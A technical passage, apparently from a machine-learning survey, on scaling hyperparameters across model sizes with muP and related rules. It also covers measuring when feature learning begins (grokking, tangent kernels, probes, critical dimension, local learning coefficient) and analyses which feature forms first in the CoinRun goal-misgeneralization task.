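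This causes a problem when muP lowers the learning rate. In the earlier example, increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 reduced the hidden learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0000625. The experimenter can either leave $\lambda$ unchanged or raise it sixteenfold to keep the product of $\lambda$ and the learning rate constant.

| Hidden layers | Width 256 | Width 4,096, same $\lambda$ | Width 4,096, $\lambda$ times 16 |
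|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Product $\eta\lambda$ | 0.0001 | 0.00000625 | 0.0001 |
| Relative update at the start | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Relative update late in training | 1.4% | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| Time scale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ in steps | 10,000 | 160,000 | 10,000 |

muP's own reasoning favours leaving $\lambda$ alone, because it calls for relative updates four times smaller at the larger width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that this reasoning holds only briefly. The relative change in a layer's output equals the relative weight update times an alignment ratio, which compares how strongly the updates and the existing weights line up with the layer's inputs. muP assumes that this ratio grows as the square root of width. In Llama-style language models, it started out that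 way but soon fell to about one at every width. From then on, equal relative updates produced equal relative changes in the activations, so the wide model needed the larger $\lambda$.

They give two reasons for the fall. The first is that an update averages over a batch. Each example's own contribution lines up with its activations, while the contributions of the other examples mostly interfere at random. With about a million tokens per batch and a few thousand inputs per layer, this interference dominates once the gradients of different examples no longer point in similar directions. The second is that weight decay removes the random initial weights, so the weights come to consist of recent updates and line up with the inputs about as well as a new update does.

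In training runs of 20 billion tokens, the best learning rate transferred well when the product $\eta\lambda$ stayed constant, and poorly when $\lambda$ alone stayed constant. With a constant product, muP's smaller learning rate mainly reduces the early updates, as a warmup would. Kosson and colleagues could sometimes replace muP's learning-rate scaling with an extra exponential warmup, but a long linear warmup was not enough.

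A ladder with a fixed $\lambda$ can therefore look correct early in training, but later its wider models can become less rich than its narrower ones. The widest model might lack a late-onset feature for this reason alone. Short experiments largely avoid the problem. At $\eta\lambda=0.0001$, 2,000 steps of weight decay shrink the initial weights by only 18%.

### Longer training

The best learning rate also depends on the length of the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that at a fixed batch size it is proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long needs half the learning rate. They lower $\lambda$ by the same factor, which keeps the product of $\eta$, $\lambda$ and the number of steps constant.

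Holding $\eta\lambda\times\text{steps}$ constant also reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. Kosson and colleagues compared runs of equal length and needed the same $\eta\lambda$ at every width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best $\eta\lambda$ falls as one over width, but its wider models also trained for longer, roughly in proportion to width. The rule doesn't always hold, because when Qiu and colleagues fixed the total compute, larger models took fewer steps and the best $\eta\lambda$ stayed constant, whereas under the rule it should have risen.

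The square-root rule is approximate too. It halves the learning rate for four times the data, whereas the curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted lowers it by about 39%. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues lowered it gradually along a cosine curve.

Training on more data by raising the batch size instead of the number of steps avoids most of these adjustments. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this, the best learning rate hardly changed as the amount of data grew, although they expect this to fail for very large batches.

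A checkpoint from the middle of a long run can't substitute for a finished short run, because the learning rate is still high at the point where a short run would already have lowered it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 learning-rate schedules and found that the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best one for a longer run. Comparing a small model's final state with a large model's halfway checkpoint therefore mixes the effect of size with that of the schedule.

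### Muon and other matrix-based optimizers

Adam rescales each weight's update separately, whereas Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole, setting all the singular values of its gradient to one. Before scaling by the learning rate, this update cannot lengthen any vector, so in a square matrix of any width it changes order-one activations by at most order one times the learning rate. Hidden layers therefore need the same Muon learning rate at every width. More generally, the learning rate for a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs should scale as $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$.

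Applying Adam's $1/n$ rule to Muon at width 4,096 would make the hidden layers learn 16 times too slowly. Qiu and colleagues found that mistakes like this in published work can also distort comparisons between optimizers. With correct scaling, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss in models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by AdamW's rules, that ratio fell below 1.1 at the largest size.

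If wider models also train for longer, $\eta\lambda$ has to fall. AdamW's learning rate $\eta$ falls with width, which lowers $\eta\lambda$ without any change to the weight decay $\lambda$. Muon's learning rate doesn't fall with width, so the experimenter has to lower $\lambda$ instead.

The $1/L$ rule for depth worked for every optimizer that Qiu and colleagues tested, from 3 to 192 layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for a combination of Muon and AdamW transferred across depths under a $1/L$ rule but not under a $1/\sqrt L$ rule.

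Shampoo and SOAP, two more elaborate matrix-based optimizers, were harder to scale. When Qiu and colleagues gave Shampoo's updates the same overall size as Adam's, the last layer's features changed by the same amount at all widths after 10 steps but less in wider networks after 1,000, so a check at the start of training would have missed the difference. Applying the optimizer to blocks of fixed size within each matrix, or normalizing each update by its largest singular value, made this difference smaller.

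### Mixture-of-experts and hybrid models

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few small networks called experts. Designers can increase the width, the number of experts or the size of each expert, but muP's width rules cover only width. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives separate rules for the router and the experts. It also tests a simpler method that applies the ordinary muP rules to each expert but not to the router. Under both methods, the best learning rate transferred across widths with a slight upward shift, although the simpler method has no theoretical guarantee of feature learning. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) also covers the number of experts and depth, by averaging over the experts and dividing their contribution by the depth.

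The missing guarantee could matter in practice. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calculates that in one way of scaling these models, plain muP makes an early layer's change in the first training step shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width. In a model sixteen times wider, that layer would change only a quarter as much. A researcher looking for an early feature in that layer might find it only in the small model.

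Hybrid models mix transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which summarize the text so far in a running state of fixed size. The standard theory behind muP doesn't cover some state-space operations. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that plain muP with AdamW still kept the best learning rate unchanged across widths from 256 to 2,048 and depths from 4 to 32. Special rules designed for state-space models did worse because their best learning rate drifted with width.

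All the methods failed the coordinate check, the standard test of whether activations stay the same size across widths early in training. Learning-rate transfer in these hybrids therefore doesn't show that their internal activations develop alike across widths. The transfer result is also fairly coarse, since neighbouring learning rates in the main sweep differed by a factor of about three. Seo and colleagues also found that removing weight decay barely mattered, but those runs lasted 2,000 steps, which they note is shorter than the time scale $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

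### Scaling up one recipe

Suppose an experimenter uses AdamW to train a model of width 256 with 4 layers for 10,000 steps. The larger model has width 4,096 and 32 layers, and trains for 40,000 steps with the same batch size. Combining muP, the $1/L$ depth rule and the training-length rule of Mlodozeniec and colleagues gives these settings:

| Setting | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on each block's output | 1 | 1/8 |
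| Hidden and output learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00003125 |
| Embedding learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Hidden and output weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Embedding weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Adam's averaging constants $\beta_1,\beta_2$ | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.975, 0.9875 |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ in the hidden layers | $10^{-8}$ | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ |

The averaging constants make Adam average gradients across four times as many steps, to match the longer run. The constant $\epsilon$, which prevents division by zero when Adam rescales a gradient, has to shrink in wider and deeper networks because their gradients are smaller. Dey and colleagues found that any sufficiently small $\epsilon$ works in practice.

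The following order makes mistakes easier to trace.

1. Run the new code with every size ratio set to one. If it doesn't reproduce the small model's loss curve, the implementation has a bug.
2. Change only the width, using the rules for the optimizer that trains each layer. If the best learning rate falls as width grows, some layer probably still has an unscaled rate. If wide Muon models learn unusually slowly, Adam's width rule may be the cause.
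3. Change the depth and divide each block's output by the depth ratio. Without this factor, deep models may diverge, or do no better than shallow ones at the old learning rate.
4. Set the batch size and number of steps, then adjust the learning rate. If the rate is too high for a long run, short trial runs will look fine and the full run will end with a worse loss than a lower rate would have given.
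5. Set weight decay last, so that $\eta\lambda\times\text{steps}$ matches the small run. A mistake here typically shows up as activations that change at similar rates across widths early in training and at different rates later.
6. Check $\epsilon$ against the typical gradient size in each layer. If it is too large, updates shrink first in the layers with the smallest gradients.
7. In mixture-of-experts and hybrid models, inspect each type of layer separately. A healthy loss can hide an early layer that hardly moves.
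8. Run the learning-rate sweeps across sizes for longer than $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps if the final experiment will be that long. Steps of a factor of two are fine enough to reveal a drift that a coarser grid would hide.

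## Detecting when feature learning begins

A correct scaling recipe lets features grow at every model size, but an experimenter still has to measure when a particular feature starts to grow in a given run. The training loss is a poor guide to this. In grokking, for example, the training loss gets close to zero long before the network generalizes, so anyone who stops training when the loss levels off will miss the feature.

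### Grokking as a late start to feature learning

Researchers initially explained grokking as the result of weight decay slowly pushing the network towards a simpler solution. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found networks that grokked without weight decay while their weights grew. They proposed that these networks first train lazily, fitting the data with their initial features, and learn new features later.

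They gave three conditions for the delay. The network must start in the lazy regime, and its initial tangent kernel must be poorly suited to the task. The training set must also be intermediate in size, large enough for the network to generalize eventually but small enough that the network can fit it without generalizing.

Their main example is a network with $N$ hidden units and fixed output weights,

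$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \phi(h)=h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2,$$

trained by plain gradient descent to compute $y=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$ for a hidden direction $\beta$. The output scale $\alpha$ controls how lazy the network is, and $\epsilon$ controls how well its initial kernel suits a quadratic target. With $D$ input coordinates, the initial kernel has eigenvalue $1/D$ for linear functions and $2\epsilon^2/D^2$ for most quadratic ones. A lazy network learns each function at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, so with $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ it learns linear functions 5,000 times as fast.

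The network therefore first fit a linear function to quadratic data, which lowered the training loss and raised the test loss. The hidden weights then turned towards $\beta$, and the test loss fell. A larger $\alpha$ delayed this fall, and a small enough $\alpha$ removed the delay. As predicted, generalization also depended on the size of the training set. With 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

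To measure how well a kernel suits a task, Kumar and colleagues used its alignment with the labels,

$$A=\frac{y^{\top}K_0\,y}{\lVert K_0\rVert_F\,\lVert y\rVert^2},$$

where $K_0$ is the table of initial kernel values for every pair of examples, $y$ lists the labels, and $\lVert K_0\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $A$ is 1 if the kernel sorts the examples exactly by label. For 100 examples that the kernel treats as unrelated, it is 0.1. In one test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel, which let them set the alignment directly. The network generalized at once on the top eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

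Changing $\alpha$ also lengthened or removed the delay in networks trained on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a kernel method that treats all the numbers alike cannot reach a low squared error on modular addition unless it is trained on a constant fraction of all possible examples. Networks whose weights stay small can generalize from a fraction that shrinks as the modulus grows. The bound for kernels does not cover classification accuracy, which can be high even when the squared error is large. In the paper's experiments, the tangent kernel appeared to change very little until the network had fitted its training data, even in a transformer trained with AdamW.

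### Features that change from the start

Later work on transformers found a less clear division between fitting and feature learning. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and tracked the effective rank of the activations just before the output layer, which is roughly the number of directions in which those activations vary. The effective rank changed continuously throughout training, even though they computed it only on training examples.

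They could also change the delay without changing the output scale. Normalizing the inputs to the transformer's feed-forward layer (the part that processes each position separately) produced the fastest generalization. Normalizing only the inputs to attention helped slightly. Within attention, normalizing the inputs that determine what each position contributes greatly sped up generalization, but when they normalized the inputs that determine where attention goes, the model did not generalize within 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

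Singh and colleagues argue that normalization helps because, without it, the feed-forward layer can use the length of its input vector to memorize examples. To test this, they recomputed the training loss with the length removed. The loss rose sharply while the network was memorizing, and rose less as the network generalized. A small change in architecture can therefore greatly shift when feature learning begins.

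Their second objection concerns the output scale as an experimental control. If the scaled output is $h=\alpha f$, the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L'(h)\,\nabla f.$$

For squared error, $\mathcal L'(h)=\alpha f-y$. When $\alpha$ is large and the initial output has not been subtracted, this error also grows with $\alpha$, so the gradient grows as $\alpha^2$. For cross-entropy, $\mathcal L'$ is the difference between a probability and a label, which is at most one in magnitude, so the gradient grows only about linearly. Adam's normalization then cancels $\alpha$ almost entirely.

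Kumar and colleagues used the usual correction for plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep the output's initial speed the same at every scale. With Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate whatever $\alpha$ is, and the output moves by $\alpha$ times that amount, so the correction is to divide the rate by $\alpha$ rather than $\alpha^2$. AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so this correction also changes the strength of the decay.

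The table shows the consequences at $\alpha=0.15$, the scale at which the delay disappeared in Kumar and colleagues' transformer. Its values are based on an assumed learning rate of 0.001 at scale 1 and an assumed weight decay of 1.

| Rule for the AdamW learning rate | Rate at $\alpha=0.15$ | Initial output speed, relative to scale 1 | Weight shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.1% |
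| Divide by $\alpha$ | 0.0067 | 1 | 0.67% |
| Divide by $\alpha^2$ | 0.044 | 6.7 | 4.4% |

Under the $\alpha^2$ rule, the network with the small output scale also has 44 times the learning rate and 44 times the weight decay per step. Either increase speeds up generalization on its own. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a larger $\alpha$ lengthened the delay under this rule, as Kumar and colleagues had found, but shortened it when the learning rate was kept constant. Singh and colleagues attribute this reversal to the sharper output probabilities that a larger $\alpha$ produces.

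The reversal shows that an output-scale sweep with AdamW can give opposite results under two reasonable learning-rate rules. It does not show that laziness is irrelevant, because a constant learning rate also skews the comparison by making the outputs of small-scale networks change more slowly. A useful control is to train at scale 1 with the learning rate and weight decay used at each of the other scales. If the delay disappears there too, changing the output scale was not needed to remove it.

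The same problem may affect a result on weight decay. At $\alpha=0.5$, Kumar and colleagues removed grokking by raising the weight decay from 1 to 5, then restored grokking by raising $\alpha$ to 1.4. They interpreted this as laziness compensating for decay. If they applied their learning-rate rule here, the actual decay per step, in units of the base learning rate, rose from 4 to 20 and then fell to about 2.6. These changes alone could then explain all three outcomes.

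### What survives of the first account

For networks trained by plain gradient descent, Kumar and colleagues' account still holds. A lazy start and a poorly aligned kernel together produce grokking, and changing either one changes the delay. Their evidence for transformers was already mixed. The transformer soon diverged from its linearized copy but still grokked. They concluded that the transition from lazy to rich training was a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism.

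In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) suggest a gentler version, in which the hidden layers learn slowly from the start while the output layer fits the training data quickly. They studied modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity (whether an even or odd number of a few hidden input bits are set). On training examples, 20 to 80 percent of the total improvement in their measure of feature quality, described below, came before test accuracy began to rise. On test examples, the share was 5 to 50 percent.

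These figures rule out a lazy phase that lasts until test accuracy rises. They are weaker evidence against the idea that features start growing once the network has fitted its training data, because part of the improvement falls between the fit and the rise in test accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues measured the earlier period, but they report the absolute change in the kernel. Their plot for the transformer has an axis that runs to 2,500, so an early change of 50 would look like zero even if it had doubled the kernel.

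In theory, feature learning can also overlap with the stage when the output layer fits the labels. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyzes two-layer networks in which the output layer first fits the labels using random hidden features. If the output weights start small, the gradient reaching the hidden layer carries information about the labels within the first few steps. As the output layer fits the data, this gradient shrinks to a level set by the weight decay. In Tian's modular addition experiment, the largest changes came first in the output weights and later in the hidden weights.

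Determining whether a network was lazy therefore requires measuring its weights, kernel or activations, because the size of the gap between fitting and generalizing does not show it.

### Weight movement and the tangent kernel

Relative weight movement is the cheapest measurement:

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert}.$$

Measuring how far the weights have moved from initialization requires only a saved copy of the initial weights, and is best done separately for each layer. Near the lazy limit with squared error, the squared distance is about $y^\top K_0^{-1}y$, where $y$ is the vector of training targets and $K_0$ is the initial kernel. The weights therefore have to move further when the initial kernel suits the task badly.

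Weight decay can cause a large relative change in the weights without any learning. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, a thousand steps of decay alone shrink the weights by 63 percent. A small change doesn't rule out feature learning either, because a ReLU network can learn features quickly while its weights move only a short distance. Comparisons across widths can also mislead, because under muP the early relative updates are smaller in wider layers even when the activations change equally.

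A change in the tangent kernel is more direct evidence of rich training. Two numbers summarize it:

$$\text{growth}=\frac{\lVert K_t\rVert_F}{\lVert K_0\rVert_F},\qquad \text{change of shape}=1-\frac{\langle K_t,K_0\rangle}{\lVert K_t\rVert_F\,\lVert K_0\rVert_F},$$

where $\langle K_t,K_0\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Both are necessary. In the two-weight network, the kernel is $(a^2+b^2)xx'$, so its shape never changes, even when training makes it a hundred times larger. In a deeper network, the kernel might keep its size while its shape changes completely.

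Computing the neural tangent kernel requires one gradient per example and output. For 200 examples and a million weights, storing the gradients takes about 0.8 gigabytes with one output and 8 gigabytes with ten. Mohamadi and colleagues used an approximation to measure the kernel on 20,000 examples. A layer with small weights can learn features even when the kernel stays nearly constant.

Researchers can track the alignment $A$ during training by replacing $K_0$ with $K_t$. Chou and colleagues use only the output layer's part of the kernel, which takes less compute because it needs no gradients. It is the inner product of the last hidden activations on two inputs. They centre the activations and labels first. Under idealized conditions, and apart from a normalization for the size of the activations, the result is proportional to the initial rate at which a new linear output layer would reduce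 squared error.

A feature can be present even when alignment is low. Suppose two classes have averages at 0.1 and −0.1 along one direction, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both vary with a standard deviation of about 3 along another. A linear classifier can separate them with 84 percent accuracy, but the irrelevant direction dominates the kernel, so the alignment is close to zero.

The difference between alignment on training and test examples can be more informative than either value alone. In Chou and colleagues' grokking runs, this difference was typically largest after the network had fit the training data but before test accuracy rose, then shrank as the network generalized. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking, but most of those runs also had different output scales, learning rates and amounts of training data, so they do not isolate the cause.

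### Comparison with a linearized copy

The most direct test of whether a network is lazy is to train its first-order expansion around the initial weights and compare the two. A lazy network should closely match this linearized copy, which starts from the same weights and trains on the same batches. Software can compute the copy's output without storing the full gradient, so training it typically takes two or three times as much compute as training the network itself. The comparison should use held-out inputs, because both models may fit the training data perfectly.

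For a safety experiment, this comparison has an advantage over a kernel distance because it measures behaviour. If the copy shows the same bad behaviour as the network, the behaviour did not require new features. If only the network shows it, something that the linear approximation leaves out caused it.

A gap between the two models can also have other causes. Weight decay pulls the network away from its initial weights and so out of the region where the linear approximation holds. With cross-entropy loss, even a very wide network can eventually leave that region because its outputs keep growing. Adam can also amplify small differences in the gradients. The step at which the two models diverge is therefore a sign that the linear approximation has failed, but the feature of interest may not appear until much later.

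### Activation changes across widths

The coordinate check measures how far each layer's activations move in the first few training steps, at several widths. For layer $\ell$ and a fixed batch of inputs, the quantity is

$$r_\ell=\frac{\lVert h_\ell(t)-h_\ell(0)\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell(0)\rVert}.$$

An experimenter might train networks of width 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 for ten steps and plot $r_\ell$ against width on log-log axes. Under muP the line should be flat. Under the $1/\sqrt n$ rule with a constant learning rate it should have a slope of −1/2, so a movement of 6 percent at width 256 becomes about 2 percent at 2,048. An upward slope means training will become unstable in wider models. The check takes minutes on small models and shows which layer has the wrong multiplier.

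Plots should show the change in the activations as well as their size, because in a lazy network the activations have the right size at every width but don't change during training. If the output weights start at zero, the hidden layers receive no gradient on the first step, so the check needs at least two steps.

We can infer little from the first ten steps about a feature that appears after thousands, as the Shampoo experiments of Qiu and colleagues showed. Repeating the measurement later in training requires only a forward pass on the fixed batch, but models of different widths must be compared at the same stage of training. A large $r_\ell$ does not show what the layer has learned, since the activations could have rotated or changed length without representing anything new.

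### Probes at saved checkpoints

To find out when a particular feature appears, a researcher can train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the feature from frozen activations, at each saved checkpoint. A rise in probe accuracy across checkpoints marks the onset. In the coin example, one probe would predict the location of the coin and another the location of the end of the level, using levels where the coin is not at the end.

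Chou and colleagues trained their probes for 200 passes through the data, with strong weight decay to discourage memorization. This takes little compute for a small model. They used the task's own labels, so the probe's accuracy can be compared with the network's. If the probe does much better than the network, the hidden layers already represent the answer, but the output layer does not yet make good use of it.

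This comparison changed the interpretation of a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits, which used 1,000 training images and initial weights six times their usual size. The probe's accuracy fell before the network's test accuracy rose. Training was making the hidden features worse, so Chou and colleagues classify the delayed rise in test accuracy as an artefact of the training recipe. Kumar and colleagues had used a similar set-up as evidence for the lazy-to-rich account.

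A probe can be accurate even on random hidden layers, so the baseline is its accuracy on the untrained network, not chance. A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to look for. As Levine points out, it may detect something merely correlated with the feature. To test whether the network uses the feature, the researcher can replace the part of the activations the probe identified with its value on another input and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

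### Critical dimension

Chou and colleagues compared several measurements on networks whose order of richness they already knew. They repeated an experiment from their earlier work, training two-layer ReLU networks to classify clouds of points at five levels of richness, each twice the one before. Test accuracy was nearly identical at all five levels. Weight movement and kernel alignment tracked some of the differences early in training but later ranked the networks in the wrong order. The alignment between hidden activations and labels also gave the wrong order in some regimes. Only critical dimension ranked all five correctly throughout training.

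Critical dimension measures how robustly the hidden activations separate the classes. Project the activations onto $k$ random directions, and let $p(k)$ be the probability that a linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly. With $N$ hidden units,

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(1-p(k)\bigr).$$

If the classes always remain separable in ten or more dimensions and never in fewer, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is 9. A lower value means that more of the possible output layers would work, whereas a probe is trained to be the single best one. For example, two long, parallel clouds of points can have a perfect dividing line between them and still overlap in most random projections, so their $N_{\text{crit}}$ would be high despite perfect probe accuracy.

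Chou and colleagues sampled 30 examples per class and solved a small optimization problem for each of 200 random vectors, which is faster than trying many projections. The computation took about a minute of processor time per checkpoint, or roughly three hours for a run with 200 checkpoints.

The evidence that $N_{\text{crit}}$ ranks richness better than other measures comes from one kind of small network with a fixed output layer. The measure also depends on the labels. If a misgeneralizing feature predicts the training labels as well as the intended feature does, learning either one can lower $N_{\text{crit}}$. The measure can therefore help show that feature learning is under way, but identifying which feature is growing requires a probe on examples that separate the two.

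### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how many nearby settings of the weights fit the data almost as well as the current one. Levine defines the learning coefficient $\lambda$ through the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume scales as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The local version includes only the volume near one solution.

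For the loss $w^2$, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the coefficient $\lambda$ is 1/2. For $a^2+b^2$, they form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. The loss $a^2b^2$ also has two weights, but its coefficient is only 1/2 because either weight can vary freely when the other is zero. A change in the coefficient during training can therefore indicate that the network has moved to a solution of different complexity, even if its loss is the same.

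Counting volumes directly is impossible in a large network, but sampling gives an estimate. Draw weights near the checkpoint $\theta^*$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau L(\theta)}$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\tau$ is large. The volume law implies that the average excess loss is about $\lambda/\tau$, so

$$\hat\lambda=\tau\bigl(\mathbb E[L(\theta)]-L(\theta^*)\bigr).$$

For $w^2$, the average excess is $1/(2\tau)$, and multiplying by $\tau$ gives the correct value of 1/2. In practice, the sampler takes noisy gradient steps while a weak penalty keeps it near the checkpoint. Sampling at each checkpoint can take hundreds or thousands of steps, repeated with several random seeds.

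The estimate depends on the sampler's step size, the penalty and $\tau$. If the checkpoint is not near a minimum, the sampler may find lower losses and return a negative value, so the method is least reliable while the loss is still falling. Levine notes that the theory concerns Bayesian prediction, and that it is an open question whether it predicts the solutions gradient descent selects. The coefficient is best used to compare checkpoints on a plateau, with identical sampler settings.

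### A measurement plan for one training run

For a network trained for 10,000 steps, the following plan needs few calculations beyond forward passes.

1. Before training, save the initial weights and fix three sets of inputs: 200 from the training data, 200 held out, and 200 on which the intended feature and the likeliest wrong feature disagree. If the run belongs to a size ladder, do the coordinate check first.
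2. Save about ten checkpoints for each tenfold increase in steps, or roughly 40 in all, as well as the untrained network. Equal spacing would put almost all of them late in the run and could miss an early onset.
3. At every checkpoint, record the training and held-out loss, the weight movement and activation change $r_\ell$ in each layer, and the last-layer alignment on training and held-out inputs.
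4. Compute the full tangent kernel on the 200 training inputs at the start, when the network first fits its training data, and at the end. Record both its growth and its change of shape.
5. Train probes for the intended and the wrong feature at every checkpoint, and measure accuracy on examples the probes have not seen. Take the onset as the first checkpoint at which a probe has covered a tenth of the distance from its untrained accuracy to its final accuracy, and stays above that level. Confirm with an intervention that the network uses the feature.
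6. Continue well past the point where the training loss levels off. If the activations or the alignment are still changing when the compute runs out, report that the feature had not appeared by step 10,000, not that the network does not learn it.
7. If the activations have moved by only a few percent and the kernel has kept its size and shape, train the linearized copy before calling the run lazy. Agreement between the two on held-out inputs supports that description. If they disagree, look for a layer that contributes little to the kernel but has changed a great deal.

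Repeating the run with two more seeds gives a rough estimate of how much the onset varies by chance. Critical dimension is a useful addition for ranking several runs by richness, and the local learning coefficient is useful when the solution may change unnoticed during a long plateau.

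## Predicting which feature forms first and whether it is the wrong one

Measurements at checkpoints show that a feature has started to grow. In simple models, we can also calculate in advance which of two competing features will grow first and whether it is the one the designers wanted.

### The coin task with two weights

We can reduce the CoinRun failure to a single decision. The input is $(1,\,cr)$, where $r$ is $+1$ if the coin is to the right and $-1$ if it is to the left, and the constant $c$ scales the coin's position in the input. The agent computes the score $w_1+w_2cr$ and goes right if the score is positive. The weight $w_1$ pushes the agent right wherever the coin is, so it carries the proxy, the feature that misgeneralizes. The weight $w_2$ pushes the agent towards the coin, which is the intended goal.

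Suppose the coin is on the right in every training episode. Every gradient is then a multiple of the same input, $(1,c)$, so a model with fixed features and weights that start at zero ends with weights proportional to $(1,c)$. When the coin is on the left, the model's score is proportional to $1-c^2$, so the agent's direction depends only on the size of $c$, one number in the encoding. The value of $1-c^2$ is 0.19 at $c=0.9$, so the agent moves away from the coin, but −0.21 at $c=1.1$, so the agent goes to the coin.

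A diagonal network, which gives each input its own pair of weights, favours the larger input much more strongly when its initial weights are small. The table shows the score for a coin on the left after training has brought the score for a coin on the right to 1. The products of the diagonal network's weight pairs start equal.

| $c$ | Fixed features | Diagonal network, products start at 0.0001 | Diagonal network, products start near zero |
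|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.10 | −0.42 | −1 |

The signs agree in every row, so richness strengthens a preference that the encoding has already set. At $c=0.9$, the fixed-feature model has almost no preference, while a very rich network favors the wrong direction as strongly as it would favor the right one.

This holds only if the two features start equally strong. If the goal's product starts at 0.01 and the proxy's at 0.0001, then at $c=0.9$ the goal reaches full size first, because its larger starting value more than makes up for its slightly slower growth. In a rich network, the random initial weights can therefore determine which feature forms first, even when the encoding makes the other grow faster.

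In a fixed-feature model trained with logistic loss (cross-entropy for two choices), the initial weights can decide the outcome only for a limited time, because their contribution to each score is fixed while the trained part keeps growing. But that time can be very long. Suppose the initial weights add −0.5 to the score for a coin on the left and nothing to the score for a coin on the right. At $c=0.9$, the trained part outgrows this contribution at about $t=67$. At $c=0.99$, this takes until about $t=10^{21}$, so in practice the initial weights decide the outcome.

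### Adding a few counterexamples

Suppose we place the coin at random in 10 percent of the episodes. The coin is then on the right in 95 percent of episodes and on the left in 5 percent. The initial pull on each weight is the average product of its input and the correct answer. For the proxy this is $0.95-0.05=0.9$. For the goal, with $c=0.5$, it is 0.5, because the coin's position always agrees with the correct answer.

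With logistic loss and small balanced weights, each product initially grows exponentially at a rate equal to its pull. If each grew alone from 0.0001, the proxy's product would reach 0.1 at $t=\ln(1000)/0.9=7.7$ and the goal's at $t=\ln(1000)/0.5=13.8$.

But the proxy and the goal share one error signal, so the goal takes longer. The proxy grows until its strength is about $\ln 19=2.9$, where its large errors on the few left-hand coins balance its small remaining errors on the many right-hand ones. By then the goal's growth rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095. When the two equations are solved together numerically, the goal reaches 0.1 at about $t=24$, and the agent first goes left for a coin on the left at about $t=70$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the proxy is visible after 800 steps, but the agent goes the wrong way for left-hand coins until about step 7,000. Training accuracy is 95 percent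 throughout that period.

A fixed-feature model is less wrong at the same stage. When each model's score for a coin on the right has reached 2, the fixed-feature model's score for a coin on the left is about 1.0, compared with 2.0 for the diagonal network.

Counterexamples also create a narrow range of $c$ in which rich training corrects the agent's early choice. At $c=0.92$, the pull is 0.92 for the goal and 0.9 for the other feature. The fixed-feature model's weights first move in proportion to these pulls, so its score for a coin on the left is proportional to $0.9-0.92^2=0.05$, and the agent goes right. In the diagonal network, the goal's product grows faster from the start. If both products start at 0.0001, the goal's product is far enough ahead when it reaches 0.5 that the agent goes left.

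### Levine's open problem

In September 2026, Levine posed a more general version of the coin task as an open problem. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the coin is at a random position in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over the random initial weights, that the trained network follows the proxy in a state where the proxy and the goal disagree. The answer should be a function of $\varepsilon$, the width and the encoding.

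Levine says it is a theorem that the encoding, not the initialization, determines the outcome for linear policies. The same holds in the standard infinite-width limits if training converges as the theory assumes. For finite-width networks, the problem is open for every $\varepsilon$, including zero, even with two hidden units.

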